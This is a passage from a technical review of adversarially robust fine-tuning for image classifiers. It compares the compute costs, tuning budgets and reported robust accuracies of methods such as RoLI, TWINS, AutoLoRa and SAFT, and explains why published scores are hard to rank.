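The compute needed for one pass also depends on the image size. A convolutional network needs about 49 times as much compute for a CIFAR image enlarged to 224×224 as for the original 32×32 image. Wang and colleagues kept the images small and divided each into 64 patches, whereas a ViT-B/16 divides a 224×224 image into 196. Training times from different papers can therefore differ severalfold even when the number of passes is the same.

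### Why adversarial linear probing can't use stored features

Adversarial linear probing also leaves the backbone unchanged, so storing its features might seem to work here too. But the attacker changes the pixels, and needs to know how each change affects the loss. For a linear head *W* on a backbone *g*, the gradient that PGD follows is

$$\nabla_x L = J_g(x+\delta)^{\top}\,W^{\top}(p-e_y)$$

The prediction error *p* − *e*<sub>*y*</sub> depends only on the features and the head. The Jacobian *J*<sub>*g*</sub> describes how every feature responds to every pixel, and multiplying by its transpose requires a backward pass through the whole backbone. Each attack step changes the image, so the backbone must also recompute its features.

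Storing the features of attacked images doesn't solve the problem, because the most harmful perturbation depends on *W* and changes as the head learns. Recomputing the perturbations only every ten epochs would remove about 90% of the attack's compute, but the head would then train mostly on outdated attacks.

### The cost of tuning and two-stage training

Published training times usually cover one run with settings already chosen. Hua and colleagues searched over four learning rates and four weight-decay values, or 16 settings, for each method and dataset. They added two lower learning rates for full fine-tuning after RoLI's first stage, giving 24 settings. The table applies these searches to the 60-epoch PGD-10 example and assumes that every run finishes.

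| Approach | Runs | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Clean linear probing, stored features | 16 | 1 forward pass |
| Clean full fine-tuning | 16 | 960 |
| Adversarial full fine-tuning | 16 | 10,560 |
| RoLI, both stages | 40 | 26,400 |
| AutoLoRa with default settings | 1 | About 750 |

A single RoLI run takes twice as much compute as adversarial full fine-tuning from a random head, or 2.5 times as much with the search included. Initialising the head by clean linear probing instead adds one forward pass per image if the features are stored. All 16 linear-probing runs in the search can use the same stored features, so the search adds almost no compute.

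AutoLoRa needs little compute only when used with its default settings. At the other extreme, the full search that Liu and colleagues list for TWINS would take 120 runs, or 79,200 passes per image. A developer can reduce all these totals by stopping poor runs early or tuning on part of the data.

A larger search also gives a method more chances to score well, so *A Guide to Robust Generalization* gives each configuration the same 140 minutes of tuning on one GPU and stops unpromising runs early. Tuning all 1,440 configurations at that rate takes up to 140 GPU-days. The whole project used about seven GPU-years, roughly six of them on prototypes and preliminary experiments.

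Equal tuning time isn't completely fair either. The networks in the study range from 5 million to 90 million parameters, so 140 minutes is enough to try many more settings on the small ones.

### Why published scores can't be ranked

Hua and colleagues compare RoLI's average accuracy of 46.25% under PGD-10 with 39.32% for AutoLoRa and 36.41% for TWINS. But RoLI uses a Swin-B with about 86 million parameters, while the other two results come from a ResNet-50 with about 25 million. Adversarial full fine-tuning of the Swin-B with a randomly initialized head reaches 40.04%, and its clean accuracy is also higher than that of either ResNet method.

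A fairer comparison measures how much each method improves on plain fine-tuning of its own backbone. The table gives average accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255 over the same five datasets.

| Method and backbone | Plain fine-tuning | With the method | Gain | Gain without Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWINS, ResNet-50 | 35.1% | 36.4% | +1.3 | +1.4 |
| RoLI, Swin-B | 40.0% | 46.3% | +6.2 | +2.6 |

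RoLI still leads TWINS, but the gap shrinks from almost 10 points to about 5, and to about 1 without Stanford Dogs. Even these gains aren't strictly comparable, since a method may help one architecture more than another. TWINS relies on batch normalization and doesn't transfer easily to a Swin, but RoLI could run on a ResNet-50, which would settle the question.

The pretraining budget matters even within one architecture. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned four robust ResNet-50s on CIFAR-100 and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255.

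| Pretraining budget | Plain fine-tuning | TWINS |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 24.76% | 25.97% |
| 2/255 | 25.79% | 26.62% |
| 4/255 | 23.47% | 26.73% |
| 8/255 | 27.71% | 28.62% |

Plain fine-tuning of the 8/255 backbone gave better robustness than TWINS did with the 4/255 backbone used in the main experiments. TWINS gained 3.3 points with the 4/255 backbone but only about 1 point with each of the other backbones. Comparing TWINS with another method on the 4/255 result alone would probably make TWINS look better than it is.

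Published results differ widely even for the same method. Robust accuracy for clean linear probing on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation size of 8/255, ranges from 0.67% to 42.2% across experiments that used different source data, architectures, attacks and treatments of batch normalization.

Papers can also split the same dataset differently. For Caltech-256, Liu and colleagues trained on 90% of the images, or about 27,500, while Hua and colleagues trained on 14,649. The Swin reached slightly higher robust accuracy than the ResNet with about half as much training data, so the published comparison may understate the Swin's advantage on this dataset.

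Checkpoint selection can matter as much as the method. Hua and colleagues kept the best validation epoch, while the main results of Liu and colleagues match their final-epoch scores on four of the five datasets. Reporting the best epoch would have raised the accuracy of plain fine-tuning under PGD-10 by an average of 1.6 points, which is more than the gain from TWINS over plain fine-tuning in the main results. This figure slightly overstates the benefit of early stopping because Liu and colleagues had no separate validation set for choosing the epoch.

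Changing the training loss can even reverse a ranking. Wang and colleagues tried three losses with the same standard ViT-B on CIFAR-10, including MART, a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255.

| Loss | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 85.04% / 41.16% | 79.51% / 38.63% | 82.55% / 41.61% |
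| TRADES | 86.24% / 41.38% | 86.26% / 38.00% | 87.00% / 41.04% |
| MART | 75.91% / 44.73% | 66.66% / 38.00% | 70.68% / 40.50% |

With the ordinary loss, SAFT was slightly more robust than full fine-tuning, but with MART it was 4.2 points less robust. Switching full fine-tuning to MART raised its robust accuracy by 3.6 points and lowered its clean accuracy by 9 points. TRADES removed LoRA's disadvantage in clean accuracy but not in robustness.

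### How the test budget changes the order

The same trained networks can rank differently when only the strength of the test attack changes. Hua and colleagues tested their Stanford Dogs networks with AutoAttack at two perturbation budgets. Each network started from a Swin adversarially pretrained at 4/255 and was trained with a randomly initialised head against PGD-7 at 8/255.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
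|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 91.55% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Adapter | 87.98% | 68.5% | 36.3% |
| Bias tuning | 87.41% | 67.3% | 35.9% |
| Visual prompts | 86.34% | 67.3% | 34.4% |
| LoRA | 84.63% | 63.3% | 32.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 65.85% | 42.5% | 20.1% |

Adversarial linear probing is the most robust method at 4/255, 5 points ahead of adapters and 31 ahead of full fine-tuning. At 8/255 it falls to fifth place, more than 5 points behind adapters. If accuracy fell in a straight line between the two budgets, linear probing and adapters would be equally robust at about 6/255.

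Hua and colleagues attribute the reversal to the backbone's pretraining budget of 4/255. A stronger test would use a backbone pretrained at 8/255. If they are right, linear probing's performance should drop much less at 8/255 with that backbone.

The effect persists when the head is initialised differently. After RoLI's first stage, adapters score 75.2% and LoRA 74.3% at 4/255, but at 8/255 LoRA scores 38.4% and adapters 37.0%. These gaps are much smaller and could be due to chance.

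Averaging robustness over attack budgets can favour a method that is less robust at the largest one. Expected robustness from 0 to 8/255, approximated from the clean score and the two AutoAttack scores, is about 67% for linear probing and 65% for adapters. Linear probing is therefore better if most attacks are likely to be weak, while adapters are better if the classifier has to withstand attacks of 8/255.

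### A large benchmark with a fixed training attack

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* controls for many of these differences. It combines 40 backbones, two losses (ordinary adversarial training and TRADES) and three protocols: full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and adversarial linear probing for 50 epochs. The training attack is always ten-step Auto-PGD at 4/255. The study doesn't include feature penalties, TWINS, RoLI or small parameter updates, so it can't rank those methods.

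The six datasets are small, with between 1,020 and 6,922 training images of objects, aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and aerial views of land. The study tests each network on clean images, on common corruptions such as blur and snow, and against AutoAttack under three separate perturbation limits: 4/255 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 75 in ℓ1. It adds up the resulting 30 accuracies, and dividing the sum by 30 gives an average. A high average can therefore come partly from high accuracy on clean or blurred images.

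The best average was 66.0% with 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, 30.4% with linear probing and 25.8% with 5 epochs of full fine-tuning. The 50-epoch score is more than twice as high as either of the others. The paper describes it as 53% and 61% higher, but those percentages are roughly how far the other two scores fall below it.

Those winners use different backbones, but the study's ranking tables also allow comparisons within each backbone. The table below shows these comparisons with the better of the two losses. The last column is for a standard backbone with the same basic architecture, also pretrained on the 1,000-class ImageNet.

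| Architecture | Robust, linear probing | Robust, full, 5 epochs | Robust, full, 50 epochs | Standard, full, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 11.3% | 11.2% | 55.4% | 54.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 25.2% | 25.8% | 49.0% | 52.0% |
| DeiT-S | 30.4% | 12.7% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 20.6% | 22.0% | 39.3% | 29.6% |
| ViT-B | 5.8% | 9.5% | 30.9% | 41.7% |

Full fine-tuning for 50 epochs worked best for every robust backbone, by 14 to 44 points. This seems to contradict the strong linear-probing results on Stanford Dogs and Caltech-256. One likely reason is that the shorter protocol gave the networks too few updates to learn the task. With a batch size of 1,042, an epoch contains only about one to seven updates, so full fine-tuning for 5 epochs makes 5 to 35. Linear probing makes 50 to 350, which may also be too few for a new head with 100 or more classes.

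The best network overall was a ConvNeXt-B with ordinary supervised pretraining, but it was pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k. When the architecture and pretraining images are the same, robust pretraining does better in three of the five pairs. It helps DeiT-S and ResNet-50 considerably, makes almost no difference to ConvNeXt-B, and does worse with ViT-B. These results are less favourable to robust backbones than those of Liu and colleagues or Hua and colleagues, perhaps because the average includes clean images, corruptions and other types of attack.

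The study recommends fine-tuning with a different loss from the one used in robust pretraining. On five of the six datasets, the best configuration with a robust backbone changed the loss this way. But all five robust backbones had used ordinary adversarial training, so changing the loss always meant switching to TRADES, which also did better overall with standard backbones. The study reports a p-value of 0.041, but if changing and keeping the loss were equally likely to win on each dataset, changing it would win on at least five of the six about 11% of the time. The results support trying TRADES but don't show that changing the loss helps in itself.

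Linear probing predicted the ranking after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning better than the 5-epoch runs did, especially with TRADES. Salman and colleagues cite a similar relationship for the clean accuracy of standard networks. The study describes linear probing as a proxy that needs little compute, but by the estimate above, 50 adversarial epochs of it take about 90% as much compute as full fine-tuning. The less reliable 5-epoch runs take 10%. To save compute when choosing a backbone, a developer could train the linear heads on stored clean features and attack only the finished classifiers, but the benchmark doesn't test how well that predicts the final ranking.
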